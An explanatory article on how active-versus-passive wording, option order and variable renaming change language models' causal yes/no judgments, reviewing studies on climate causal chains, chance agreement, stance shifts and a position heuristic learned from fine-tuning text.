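# How Rewording and Word Order Change Language Models' Causal Judgments

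## Causal questions and the rewordings that should not change their answers

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. People ask chatbots built on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, what causes what, for example whether a medicine brought on a rash or which of two faults in a machine led to the other. A causal judgment is a model's answer to whether one event or variable causes another, or which of the two is the cause. These judgments can change when only the wording of the question changes. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (Ma, 2024), a survey of the field, listed this sensitivity among the common problems of models at the time. One suspected reason is the position heuristic, a tendency to treat the event mentioned first as the cause.

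### One relation asked in several ways

It is well established that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarette smokers are 15 to 30 times more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer or die from it, according to the CDC's *Lung Cancer Risk Factors*. The correct answer to "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" is therefore "yes". "Is lung cancer caused by smoking?" must get the same answer, because the passive voice changes the order of the nouns but not which one is the cause. "Does lung cancer cause smoking?" swaps cause and effect, so the correct answer is "no". The answer to its passive form, "Is smoking caused by lung cancer?", is also "no". Smoking comes first in one of the "yes" questions and one of the "no" questions, so the order of the nouns alone does not indicate the answer.

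The statistician Ronald Fisher seriously raised the reversed question about smoking and lung cancer. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he argued that the two might be associated because an early stage of the disease induces people to smoke, or because a person's genes influence both. Those explanations have since been rejected, but it remains true that an association alone doesn't show what causes what. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, explain why. The joint probability of X and Y can be written as P(X)P(Y|X), which suits "X causes Y", or as P(Y)P(X|Y), which suits "Y causes X". Because the two products are equal, data on two variables alone fit either direction equally well. Determining the direction requires something else, such as an experiment or an expert's knowledge. A language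 model that sees only the names of two variables has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

Most causes also work through intermediate steps. Smoking causes cancer mainly by damaging DNA, as Cancer Research UK's *Smoking, tobacco and cancer* explains. A more technical review, *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, explains that enzymes turn substances in the smoke into reactive compounds that attach to DNA, and that errors in repairing the damage leave mutations. Whether smoking is a *direct* cause of lung cancer therefore depends on which variables are listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a direct cause as one whose influence does not pass through any other variable in the chosen set. If the set contains only smoking and lung cancer, smoking is a direct cause, but adding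 DNA damage to the set makes it an indirect one. The answer to "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" is "yes" with either set, but the answer to "Does smoking directly cause lung cancer?" may not be, so adding "directly" changes the question's meaning.

Sometimes causation runs both ways. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda et al., 2025) gives the example of polar ice. Melting makes the surface less reflective, so it absorbs more of the sun's energy, and the extra warmth melts more ice. The correct answer to both "Does warming cause ice to melt?" and "Does melting ice cause warming?" is "yes". In another of the paper's examples, pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees lets soil and pollutants wash into rivers. Pollution and tree loss seem to cause each other, but the pollution that harms the trees is in the air,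 while the pollution that results from losing them is in the water. A short noun phrase without context can easily change meaning in this way, and a model that answers "yes" in both directions has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Question formats

The simplest format is a yes/no question about a pair of events. Allein and colleagues used it, with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". Other tests ask the model to choose between options. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) includes both formats in its benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Given an event such as lava flowing from a volcano, a model either judges whether a second event is causally related to it or picks the more likely cause from two options. A model choosing between two causes can assume that one is right, whereas a yes/no question leaves open whether any causal link exists. A result from one format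 may therefore not carry over to another. In results that Ma compiled, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 92% right on COPA, a set of everyday cause-and-effect questions, when it chose between options and 66% when it answered yes or no. GPT-4 got 90% and 80%.

The choice can also be between causal directions. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) reproduces a three-way version that it credits to Kıcıman and colleagues: changing A causes a change in B, changing B causes a change in A, or there is no causal relationship. Each question covers one pair, so n variables need n(n−1)/2 questions. Yes/no questions need twice as many because each direction is a separate question. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) asked each yes/no question in five wordings, so a graph of five variables took 100 questions.

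In a third format, the question follows a story. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, had models write short narratives around a fixed chain of events and then asked whether one event caused another. The story determines the correct answer, even when it conflicts with what a reader knows. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to increased happiness, so the correct answer to whether the job led to happiness is "yes".

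The most formal questions start from a structural causal model: a set of variables, with equations and probabilities, that states which variables determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a gas grill. Two of its equations are:

- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Intervening on the flame means removing its equation and setting its value directly, for instance by lighting kerosene in the grill. The new flame then determines how the meat cooks but leaves the gas level unchanged, and this asymmetry gives causation its direction in the model.

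The CLadder benchmark (Jin et al., 2023) contains roughly 10,000 yes/no questions of this kind. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) describes its three levels. At the observational level, for example, a question might be about how common lung cancer is among smokers, P(Y | X = x). An interventional question might be about how common it would be if everyone had to smoke, P(Y | do(X = x)). A counterfactual question might be about whether a particular smoker with lung cancer would have avoided it by not smoking. The structural model determines the correct answer, whatever the variables are called.

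### Four kinds of change

A meaning-preserving rewording changes how a question is worded but should not change its correct answer. A flip occurs when a model gives different answers to two wordings that should have the same answer. Three of the four changes below normally preserve meaning. The fourth, reversal, should change the answer when causation runs in only one direction.

| Change | Before | After | Correct answer |
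|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Is lung cancer caused by smoking? | Stays "yes" |
| Reordering | (A) Smoking causes lung cancer. (B) Lung cancer causes smoking. | (A) Lung cancer causes smoking. (B) Smoking causes lung cancer. | Same statement, new letter |
| Renaming | Smoking causes tar deposits, which cause lung cancer. Does smoking cause lung cancer? | X1 causes X2, which causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? | Stays "yes" |
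| Reversal | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Does lung cancer cause smoking? | Becomes "no" |

Each of the first three rewordings should preserve the answer only under certain conditions. Active and passive sentences normally describe the same relation, though they may not always mean the same thing. Reordering a list of options is safe, but reordering the sentences of a text can change its meaning. In an early project on GPT-3, Hobbhahn and Lieberum switched the sentences "My car got dirty. I washed the car." and asked again which was the cause. In the new order, a reader could reasonably suppose that the car got dirty after the wash. Their other example avoids this problem because if the blue ball hit the red ball and the red ball hit the green one, blue started the chain in either sentence order. Yamin and colleagues guarded against the ambiguity with explicit causal phrases. One of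 their stories begins with a charity fundraiser, followed by the earlier wine tasting that led to it and then the art exhibition that led to the tasting.

Renaming the variables in a causal question preserves its answer only when the question contains everything needed to answer it. Yu and Zhou replace "smoking" with X1 and "cancer" with X2 in questions that also supply the causal relations and the probabilities, which stay the same after the renaming. Without that information, "Does X1 cause X2?" can't be answered.

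Some near-synonyms are not in the table because they differ in meaning. "Are smoking and lung cancer causally related?" has the same answer in either order, so it is not equivalent to "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" Zečević and colleagues used both kinds of wording on GPT-3, GPT-4, Luminous and OPT. The directional wordings produced a larger share of one-way links in every combination of model and data set that they scored except one, where the share did not change. This difference is reasonable because the two kinds of question differ in meaning. It is harder to justify that GPT-3 also produced noticeably different causal graphs under alternate wordings.

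The test should include reversal because a model that always answers "yes" will never change its answer. When Zečević and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt (the text a model receives), Luminous and OPT sometimes answered every question with the same word. On one set of questions, always answering "yes" would have scored 75%.

### From a prompt to "yes" or "no"

A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose that after a yes/no question it gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens. Yu and Zhou rescale the two so that they add up to one, and take the larger as the model's confidence:

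confidence = max(p(yes), p(no)) / (p(yes) + p(no))

In this example, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token, here "yes". Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one in ten of its yes/no answers would be "no". A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less random. Zečević and colleagues switched off this randomness so that chance variation would not be mistaken for an effect of wording. However, a rewording can lower the rescaled probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the greedy answer.

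The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and unlike a change of prompt, it alters the parameters. Ma reports that Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on questions about pairs of variables, and its accuracy on that task rose from 75% to 90%.

### Recall or reasoning

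In 2023, two groups of researchers interpreted language models' success on causal questions in opposite ways. Kıcıman and colleagues, as Ma recounts, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given only variable names, beat the best existing methods at telling cause from effect in standard sets of real-world pairs. Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They conjectured that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and training favoured repeating it. For example, a model need not infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature, because Wikipedia has an article on it. They conceded that tracing answers back to the training data was nearly infeasible, and tested only whether models give the right causal facts, with mixed results. They also pointed out that the compilers of one of the standard sets do not guarantee that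 every causal direction in it is correct. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, took the middle position that models can answer from existing causal knowledge but cannot yet satisfactorily discover new knowledge.

Models may score high on familiar causal questions because they recall the answers. Srivastava and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Kıcıman paper, gave models such as GPT-4 only the name of a well-known causal graph and its list of variables. On three small graphs, the models supplied every link correctly. A method that relies on a language model scored 0.93 out of 1 on one of those graphs, but 0.54 on a graph of similar size from a recent Alzheimer's study. Srivastava and colleagues add that recall can still be useful to scientists, since most studies mix known variables with new ones.

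Yu and Zhou explain that the two readings are hard to tell apart because an ordinary benchmark question contains both causal structure and everyday vocabulary, and a model could be using either. Rewording changes the vocabulary but keeps the causal structure. When the variables become X1 and X2, a model that has only memorized "smoking causes cancer" can no longer use that memory, while a model that works from the relations in the question still has what it needs. Switching to the passive voice is a weaker test, because training text also contains many sentences about cancers caused by smoking.

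## Asking the same causal question in active and passive voice

Allein and colleagues asked nine language models causal questions in both the active and the passive voice. When a question identified the cause and the effect correctly, the models usually gave the same answer in both voices. When a question reversed the two, the answers disagreed more often in all nine models. The researchers attribute this to the position heuristic, but other explanations also fit the results, and some don't involve which noun comes first.

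### Causal chains about climate change

The study began with 276 cause-effect pairs from English-language arguments about climate change, 95 from Reddit and 181 from X. Argumentation experts had extracted the pairs by hand from posts by believers and skeptics, rewriting each cause and effect as a noun phrase. A post that described ocean acidification as a direct result of CO2 emissions became "CO2 emissions → ocean acidification". Some pairs are vaguer, such as "business → climate change", which came from a complaint about "business-as-usual".

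The models had to fill in the steps between each cause and its effect. A single prompt defined a causal chain and asked for all possible chains between the two events, without any worked examples. One chain from an excess of CO2 to an increase in global plant biomass passed through atmospheric humidity, photosynthesis and plant growth. Six models were general-purpose (GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron, Mistral Nemo, Mixtral and Phi-4-mini). The other three (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1) were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Allein and colleagues posted the study in October 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the LREC conference in May 2026. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

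The paper reports a total of 16,230 chains, containing 83,688 links from one event to the next. Its counts for the individual models add up to 17,095 chains and 87,355 links, and the difference equals o1's output for the Reddit pairs. The models contributed unevenly. Llama 3.1 Nemotron produced 17,926 of the 63,269 links for the X pairs and wrote 173 chains for a single pair. One of Phi-4-mini's chains had 523 links, while chains from the other eight models averaged about four to five.

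Allein and colleagues turned every link into four yes/no questions. For a link from excessive rainfall to flooding, the questions would be:

- Does excessive rainfall cause flooding? (forward, active)
- Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall? (forward, passive)
- Does flooding cause excessive rainfall? (reversed, active)
- Is excessive rainfall caused by flooding? (reversed, passive)

The researchers tested each model's consistency with itself by asking it about causal links it had generated. A model's forward and reversed scores therefore cover the same events, but a gap between two models' scores may reflect only differences in the links they generated.

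### How often the answers changed

The models answered "yes" to most of the forward questions in the active voice, and the reasoning models differed little from the others. Allein and colleagues therefore call the models self-consistent, meaning that a model later affirms a link it generated itself, and confident. "Confident" here means only that the model answers "yes", since they did not measure the probability it assigned to that answer. The models also answered "yes" to around half of the reversed questions.

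The researchers compared the voices with two measures. The Hamming distance is the share of links on which the active and passive answers differ. The Jaccard dissimilarity is the same share, counted only among links that got at least one "yes". Because it leaves out the links that got "no" in both voices, it is never smaller than the Hamming distance. Suppose that out of 100 links, 40 get "yes" in both voices, 20 get "yes" in only one, and 40 get "no" in both. The Hamming distance is 20/100, or 0.20, and the Jaccard dissimilarity is 20/60, or 0.33.

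Across all nine models and both sets of pairs, both measures fell between 0.09 and 0.24 for forward links and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links, so every model's answers were less consistent on the reversed links. Allein and colleagues conclude that the models are susceptible to position heuristics and rely more on associative pattern matching than on genuine causal reasoning in their judgments.

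### What each strategy would answer

A model that matches patterns by association will give different answers from one that relies on position. If C causes E but E does not cause C, a model that only registers whether the two events go together will say "yes" to all four questions.

A model can use position in two ways. It may have learned that C causes E but parse the passive incorrectly, taking the first event mentioned as the proposed cause. It then treats "Is E caused by C?" as "Does E cause C?" and answers "no". Alternatively, it may parse the question correctly but have no information about C and E, and default to treating the first event mentioned as the cause. This model also answers "no" to "Is E caused by C?", but the two models answer the reversed questions differently.

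| Question | Correct answer | Misreading the passive | Guessing from order | Association alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does C cause E? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is E caused by C? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Does E cause C? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Is C caused by E? | no | yes | no | yes |

None of these strategies explains the results by itself. Association explains why models affirm reversed links, but a model that relied on it would never change its answer between voices. A model that misread the passive or guessed from word order would change its answer on every link, forward or reversed, so neither strategy explains why models did worse on reversed links. If a model used either one for both the forward and reversed questions about a link, that link would add to the forward disagreement, which never exceeded 0.24. A model can therefore have handled at most about a quarter of its links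 this way, and the most consistent model less than a tenth. A model could still fall back on word order only for certain reversed questions, where it has less information to rely on.

The direction of the flips would help to tell the strategies apart. On reversed links, misreading the passive turns an active "no" into a passive "yes", while guessing from order turns an active "yes" into a passive "no". Both of the study's measures count the two kinds of flip together, so the published distances are compatible with either kind or an even mixture of both. Even a clear direction would not always identify the strategy, because guessing from order produces the same answers as a general tendency to agree with active questions and reject passive ones. Misreading the passive is easier to identify because it makes "yes" less common in forward passives and more common in reversed ones.

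A model can also rely on the order of events in its training text, which this test would not detect. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi et al., 2024), the study's source for the position heuristic, examined this kind of order. A model that had picked up "C causes E" from text in which C usually came first would get all four questions right in either voice.

### How much disagreement to expect by chance

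The amount of disagreement also depends on how often a model says "yes" at all. Suppose that it says "yes" to a share p of the questions in each voice, and that its two answers about a link are unrelated. They differ when the active answer is "yes" and the passive "no", or the other way round, so:

expected Hamming distance = 2p(1 − p)

With a "yes" rate of 90%, the chance that two independent answers differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. For the Jaccard dissimilarity, the chance that both answers are "yes" is 0.9², or 0.81, and the chance that at least one is "yes" is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. The dissimilarity is then 1 − 0.81/0.99, which is also about 0.18. At a "yes" rate of 50%, the two values are 0.50 and 0.67.

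| "Yes" rate in both voices | Hamming distance by chance | Jaccard dissimilarity by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The forward scores of 0.09 to 0.24 are roughly what a model would get if its answers to the two wordings were unrelated and it answered "yes" 86% to 95% of the time. For example, a program that ignored the question and answered "yes" at random 90% of the time would score 0.18. Allein and colleagues report only that a majority of forward answers were "yes", so the actual rates could be in that range. Low disagreement on forward links is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the two wordings as the same question.

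On reversed links, models' answers in the two voices may agree more often than chance would predict. If a model says "yes" to half of the reversed questions in each voice and has a Jaccard dissimilarity of 0.51, the worst score in the study, it says "yes" in both voices for about 33% of links, in only one voice for 34%, and in neither for 33%. Its answers differ on 34% of links, whereas unrelated answers would differ on 50%. But "around half" describes the models in general, and a model that affirmed 70% of reversed links in each voice would have a Jaccard dissimilarity of 0.46 by chance, not far from 0.51. Without each model's "yes" rates in both voices, the raw distances cannot show whether voice confuses models more on reversed links than on forward ones. Measures that correct for chance agreement exist for this purpose.

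The fall in "yes" rates could produce the pattern in another way, even if the passive voice has the same effect on every question. Suppose it lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.1. A forward answer that falls from 0.9 to 0.8 is still "yes", while a reversed answer that falls from 0.55 to 0.45 becomes "no". The reversed answer changes because its probability started closer to 0.5, not because the model is more sensitive to voice on that question.

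These calculations undermine the argument that more disagreement on reversed links shows a position heuristic. The answers are still unreliable, though. When asked whether an effect brings about its cause, each of these models gives different answers in the active and passive voice for at least a quarter of links.

### Separating voice from random variation

Some of those answers might have differed even without a change of voice. To save computing costs, Allein and colleagues ran each model only once on each question. If a model samples its answers at random and has a 50% chance of saying "yes" to a particular question, two runs with identical wording will disagree half the time. At a 90% chance, they will disagree 18% of the time. This follows from the same formula as before, so disagreement is again more likely where the model is less sure. With only one run in each voice, we can't distinguish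 this variation from an effect of the passive.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, made that separation for questions about policy rather than causation. They asked four small open models how far they agreed with policy statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and collected 30 answers for every wording. Of their 239 statements, 194 had a workable passive. Their other rewordings included support-verb constructions, which replace a verb with a verb and a noun ("request" becomes "make a request for"), and wh-clefts, which move the emphasis ("What the organizers should be able to request is a certificate").

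Huang and colleagues split the variation in the answers into a part due to repeated sampling and a part due to wording, and converted each variance into a typical difference on the scale by doubling it and taking the square root. The conversion gives these differences, in points:

| Model | Same wording, asked again | Support verb | Passive | Wh-cleft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
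| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The passive changed the answers more than repetition did in all four models, though only slightly in Qwen3-14B. Voice alone can therefore affect answers. It remains unclear whether it does so for causal questions and in the larger models that Allein and colleagues tested. This test measured agreement with a policy, which has no correct answer, and used a seven-point scale, which shows small shifts that a yes/no question would hide.

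The wh-cleft results count against the idea that order of mention explains such shifts. A wh-cleft mentions the organizers before the certificate, as the active sentence does, yet it shifted the answers more than the passive did in every model. The support-verb sentences also keep this order, and they shifted the answers least. An unusual sentence structure may be enough to shift an answer, whatever the order of the nouns.

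Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the models these shifts arise. They ran a model on the original statement, saved its internal state just before the answer, and copied that state into a run on the reworded statement. Copying the state from the middle-to-late layers tended to restore the original answer. They could test the passive this way only in Gemma-3-4B, because it changed too few answers in the other models to analyse. The pattern for the passive was much the same as for clefts and negations. They therefore found no sign of a mechanism specific to the passive in the later processing, but the experiment does not identify where the effect of the wording begins.

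### Reversed questions that deserve a "yes"

The four-question table applies only if causation runs one way. Allein and colleagues acknowledge that in climate science it often runs both ways, as with melting ice and warming. If half of the links ran both ways, a model would be right to affirm half of the reversed questions.

A follow-up, *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026), gives some idea of how common such links are. It checked links from the same nine models against reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Two annotators extracted 653 cause-effect pairs from 170 statements in the reports. Chaining those pairs (if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C) produced a database of 1,560 pairs. The researchers could check 545 of the 76,812 links for the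 X data, and the database supported 95% of those in the stated direction only. For the Reddit data, it supported 140 of the 141 links they could check in the stated direction only.

If the checkable links were typical, a model that always judged the direction correctly would answer yes to about 5% of the reversed questions, far fewer than half. But these links make up only 0.7% of the total, so they may not be typical. A report on how emissions cause warming may not discuss the reverse, so a reversed link can be true even if it is missing from the database. The matching is also crude, because Allein and Moens compared events by their spelling and accepted a similarity of 0.75 or more. By their formula, "increased rainfall" and "decreased rainfall" score 0.89. Feedback loops probably explain some of the reversed links that the models affirmed, but they would have to be much more common than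 this check suggests to explain most of them.

For the same reason, two-way links can't explain much of the disagreement between voices. A model should answer "yes" about a two-way link in both the active and the passive. These links do make the 50% figure less damning, because some reversed questions deserve a "yes".

Allein and colleagues also asked people about the chains, though not about the wording. The researchers scored a chain as intact if every link got "yes" forward and "no" reversed, both in the active voice. This is a demanding test, since a model that affirmed every forward link and a random half of the reversed ones would pass a four-link chain only one time in 16. The reasoning models produced more intact chains than the general-purpose ones, apart from GPT-4o. The correlation between a chain's length and the share of its links that a model accepted was positive in some models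 and negative in others, so longer chains did not consistently do worse.

For the human evaluation, the researchers chose 18 of the pairs from X and two of o1's chains for each pair, the one the models most agreed was intact and the one they most agreed was broken. Ten master's and doctoral students from a communication faculty judged the chains, four to each chain. None of the students knew that a language model had written them. By majority vote, they found 27 of the 36 chains intact and 24 logically coherent.

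The students barely agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.084 for intactness and 0.035 for coherence. They also disagreed with the models on half of the chains. The researchers had picked equal numbers of intact and broken chains, and tossing a coin for each one would have matched the models as often on average. The students unanimously approved one chain that most models rejected, which ran from climate change through ocean acidification to species at risk of extinction. The rejection is defensible because the main cause of acidification is CO2 dissolving in seawater, not climate change.

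The students agreed so little that their majority votes are a poor standard for judging the models and only slightly support the paper's statement that human evaluation confirmed the quality of the chains. The votes are even less relevant to voice, because the students judged whole chains in context and never answered the four questions. The study therefore has no human rate of disagreement to compare with the models' 0.25 to 0.51.

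### Whether the two voices ask the same thing

Another objection is that changing the voice of a general statement can change its meaning. "Beavers build dams" is true, but "Dams are built by beavers" sounds false because people build so many dams. Beavers are the builders in both sentences, but the active sentence generalizes about beavers and the passive one about dams.

Causal questions about kinds of events can differ in the same way. The answer to "Does deforestation cause climate change?" is yes, since clearing forests releases CO2. But a natural reply to "Is climate change caused by deforestation?" is that burning fossil fuels is the main cause. Similarly, with "business → climate change", a person could accept that business causes climate change but hesitate to agree that climate change is caused by business, because the passive wording can suggest that nothing else contributed.

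The difference resembles the one between predicting an effect and diagnosing a cause. In a hypothetical region, nine out of ten heat waves ruin the harvest, but only one ruined harvest in ten follows a heat wave, because pests and floods do most of the damage. The probability of the effect given the cause, P(E|C), is 0.9, while the probability of the cause given the effect, P(C|E), is 0.1. Someone may think of the first number when asked "Do heat waves cause crop failure?" and the second when asked "Is crop failure caused by heat waves?" On a literal reading, both questions ask whether heat waves ever bring about crop failure, so the answer to both is "yes". But an answer limited to "yes" or "no" can't include the qualification "among other things".

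Passives can shift the meaning in other ways too. In one of the policy statements that Huang and colleagues reworded, event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. In the passive version, the certificate should be able to be requested, so "able" now describes the certificate instead of the organizers. The researchers checked every rewording by hand but warn that small changes of meaning may remain.

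This objection is serious for the forward links. Most events in a climate debate have several causes, so a "yes" to the active question and a "no" to the passive one may reflect a difference that a careful speaker would also notice. Some of the forward disagreement of 0.09 to 0.24 may therefore not be error.

This objection is much weaker for the reversed links, on which the study's conclusion rests. If flooding never causes excessive rainfall, the answer should be "no" whether the question is about what flooding leads to or where rainfall comes from. The objection can justify different answers about a reversed link only where the reverse effect is real but minor. Melting ice, for instance, does cause warming but is not its main cause. To explain the disagreement on reversed links this way, at least a quarter of every model's links would have to be feedback loops with a minor reverse effect,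 and the comparison with the IPCC reports does not suggest that such loops are so common.

### How people read the same sentences

People also draw causal conclusions from statements that report only an association, as Gershman and Ullman (2023) found in *Causal Implicatures from Correlational Statements*. From "X is associated with Y", participants tended to infer that Y causes X. From "X is associated with an increased risk of Y", they tended to infer that X causes Y, so they were not simply assuming that the cause comes first. These results make the models' tendency to treat related events as causes seem less peculiar to machines. They don't justify changing an answer between active and passive voice, because a question with the verb "cause" states the relation and its direction explicitly in either voice.

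The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira's work on passives is closer to the models' task. In *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences* (2003), Ferreira had people listen to simple sentences and name who did the action or who it was done to. They made more mistakes with passives than with actives, especially when the sentence described something implausible, such as "The dog was bitten by the man". A rare construction that puts the doer first, "It was the man who bit the dog", was about as easy for them as an ordinary active sentence. Ferreira concluded that listeners sometimes assume the first noun is the doer and settle for an interpretation that makes sense.

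If models did the same, their errors would fall mostly on the reversed passives. Misreading "Is lung cancer caused by smoking?" gives "Does lung cancer cause smoking?", an odd question that might prompt a second look. Misreading "Is smoking caused by lung cancer?" gives the familiar question "Does smoking cause lung cancer?", whose answer is "yes". A model that misread passives only when the result was plausible would answer "yes" to all four questions except "Does lung cancer cause smoking?". Its active and passive answers would match for the forward links and differ for the reversed ones. Allein and colleagues found this asymmetry, which a uniform position heuristic fails to predict.

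A selective version of the heuristic is therefore a plausible explanation, as is random variation near the point where "yes" becomes "no". Selective misreading should make "yes" more common in reversed passives than in reversed actives, while random variation should produce about equal numbers of flips in both directions. Allein and colleagues have released their code and all the generated links, so rerunning the experiment, repeating each question several times and counting the flips in each direction could distinguish between the two explanations.

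## How models learn to take the first-mentioned event as the cause

Writers often name a cause before its effect, so a model can learn from its training text to take the first-mentioned event as the cause (a position heuristic). To test this, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, generated their own training text and fine-tuned models on sentences that always named the same event of a pair first. The models learned that order and did not use what the sentences said about the events.

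### What next-word training rewards

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that the actual next token in each text becomes more probable. The penalty for each token is called the loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token, given everything before it)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

Suppose a text describes 100 numbered events, and after event10 it always mentions one of five others, such as event12, each equally often. After "event10 preceded event", the model has to predict a number. Before it has learned which numbers follow event10, it gives each of the 100 numbers a probability of 1/100, for an average loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. Once it has learned the five numbers, it can give each a probability of 1/5, and the loss falls to ln 5, or about 1.6.

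If every sentence uses "preceded" or a synonym, understanding the verb would not lower the loss any further, because the verb does not help predict which number comes next. The verb becomes useful only if the text also contains sentences such as "event10 followed event3". The likely numbers after event10 then depend on whether the verb is "preceded" or "followed".

This training also works in only one direction. The sentence "event10 preceded event12" trains the model to predict 12 from 10 but not 10 from 12, because the model sees only the words to the left of the one it is predicting.

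### A world of 100 numbered events

Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can work out causal relations that its training text never states, so they invented events that no existing text describes. A program generated a causal graph of 100 events, named event1 to event100, and assigned each event a time and place so that causes always came before their effects. It then used the graph and these assignments to produce several data sets of 40,000 scenarios each, with 36,000 for training and 4,000 for validation. Each scenario is a handful of short statements, such as "event67 occurred prior to event71."

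The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on two versions of the statements about time. One version always named the earlier event first, using five wordings, such as "X preceded Y" and "X happened before Y". The other always named the later event first, as in "Y followed X" and "Y happened after X". Both versions give the same information, and neither mentions causes.

The researchers tested the model on pairs of events in which X causes Y in the hidden graph. For each pair, they compared three options: X causes Y, Y causes X, or there is no causal relation. They wrote each option as several sentences ending in an event number and computed the probability the model gave that number given the rest of the sentence. The option with the highest average probability across wordings counted as the model's choice. The table gives the share of pairs for which the model chose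 "X causes Y". Random guessing would choose it a third of the time.

| Training sentences | Test names X first ("X can cause Y") | Test names Y first ("Y is caused by X") |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model scored 100% when the events appeared in the same order in the test sentence as in the training sentences, and 0% when they didn't. The 100% score is therefore not evidence that the model understood the relation between the events.

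To see how the scoring leads to these numbers, suppose that event10 causes event12 and that the model was trained on "event10 preceded event12" and similar sentences. In those sentences, event12 often comes after event10, but event10 never comes after event12.

| Start of the test sentence | Final number | Does the order match training? | Relation expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| event10 can cause event… | 12 | Yes | event10 causes event12 |
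| event12 can cause event… | 10 | No | event12 causes event10 |
| event12 is caused by event… | 10 | No | event10 causes event12 |
| event10 is caused by event… | 12 | Yes | event12 causes event10 |

Joshi and colleagues report that after reading "X happens before Y", models almost always predicted "X is caused by Y". This sentence keeps X and Y in the familiar order, but the passive voice makes Y the cause. In the active voice, the same order gives the correct relation, "X causes Y".

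Two further tests support this reading. In the first, the researchers replaced the causal sentences with non-causal ones, such as "X is related to Y", and the results hardly changed. After training on "X preceded Y", the scores were 98.14% when the order matched and 0.92% when it did not. After training on "Y followed X", they were again 100% and 0%. In the second test, the researchers wrote every option in both orders, so that no option had an advantage from word order. The model trained on "X preceded Y" then chose "X causes Y" for only 23.14% of pairs, which is below chance, so it had not concluded from the text that X causes Y.

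Strictly speaking, the model learned that X comes before Y in text, not that the first-mentioned event is the cause. It preferred any sentence with that order, including passive ones that name the effect first. If this preference carried over to yes/no questions, the model would give the same answers as if it were misreading the passive, one of the strategies that the active-passive test could not rule out.

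The effect also appeared with statements about place. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on sentences about whether two events happened in the same location, always naming X first, and tested it on pairs with no causal relation. It chose "X causes Y" for 90.5% of pairs when the test named X first and 6.5% when it named Y first. It chose the correct option, "no causal relation", at most 3.5% of the time in both cases. When the researchers wrote the options in both orders, it chose correctly for 68% of pairs, so it had learned some information about place.

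### What weakened the heuristic

Varying the order in the training text made a large difference. Joshi and colleagues mixed the two kinds of sentence about time, using the less common order for 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the statements. The gap between matching and non-matching test sentences shrank even at 10% or 20%.

The likely reason is that the verb now helps with prediction, since different events come after "event10 preceded" and "event10 followed". A simpler possibility is that, with 10% mixing, the model saw many of the tested pairs in both orders during training. A hundred events form only 4,950 pairs, and 36,000 scenarios with several statements each probably mentioned most pairs many times. The experiment does not show whether mixing the order of some pairs would help with pairs that appear in only one order.

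The larger Llama 2 models, 13B and 70B, also relied on the order of events alone after fine-tuning on text where that order was fixed. This is unsurprising if using the verb doesn't help predict that text, whatever the model's size.

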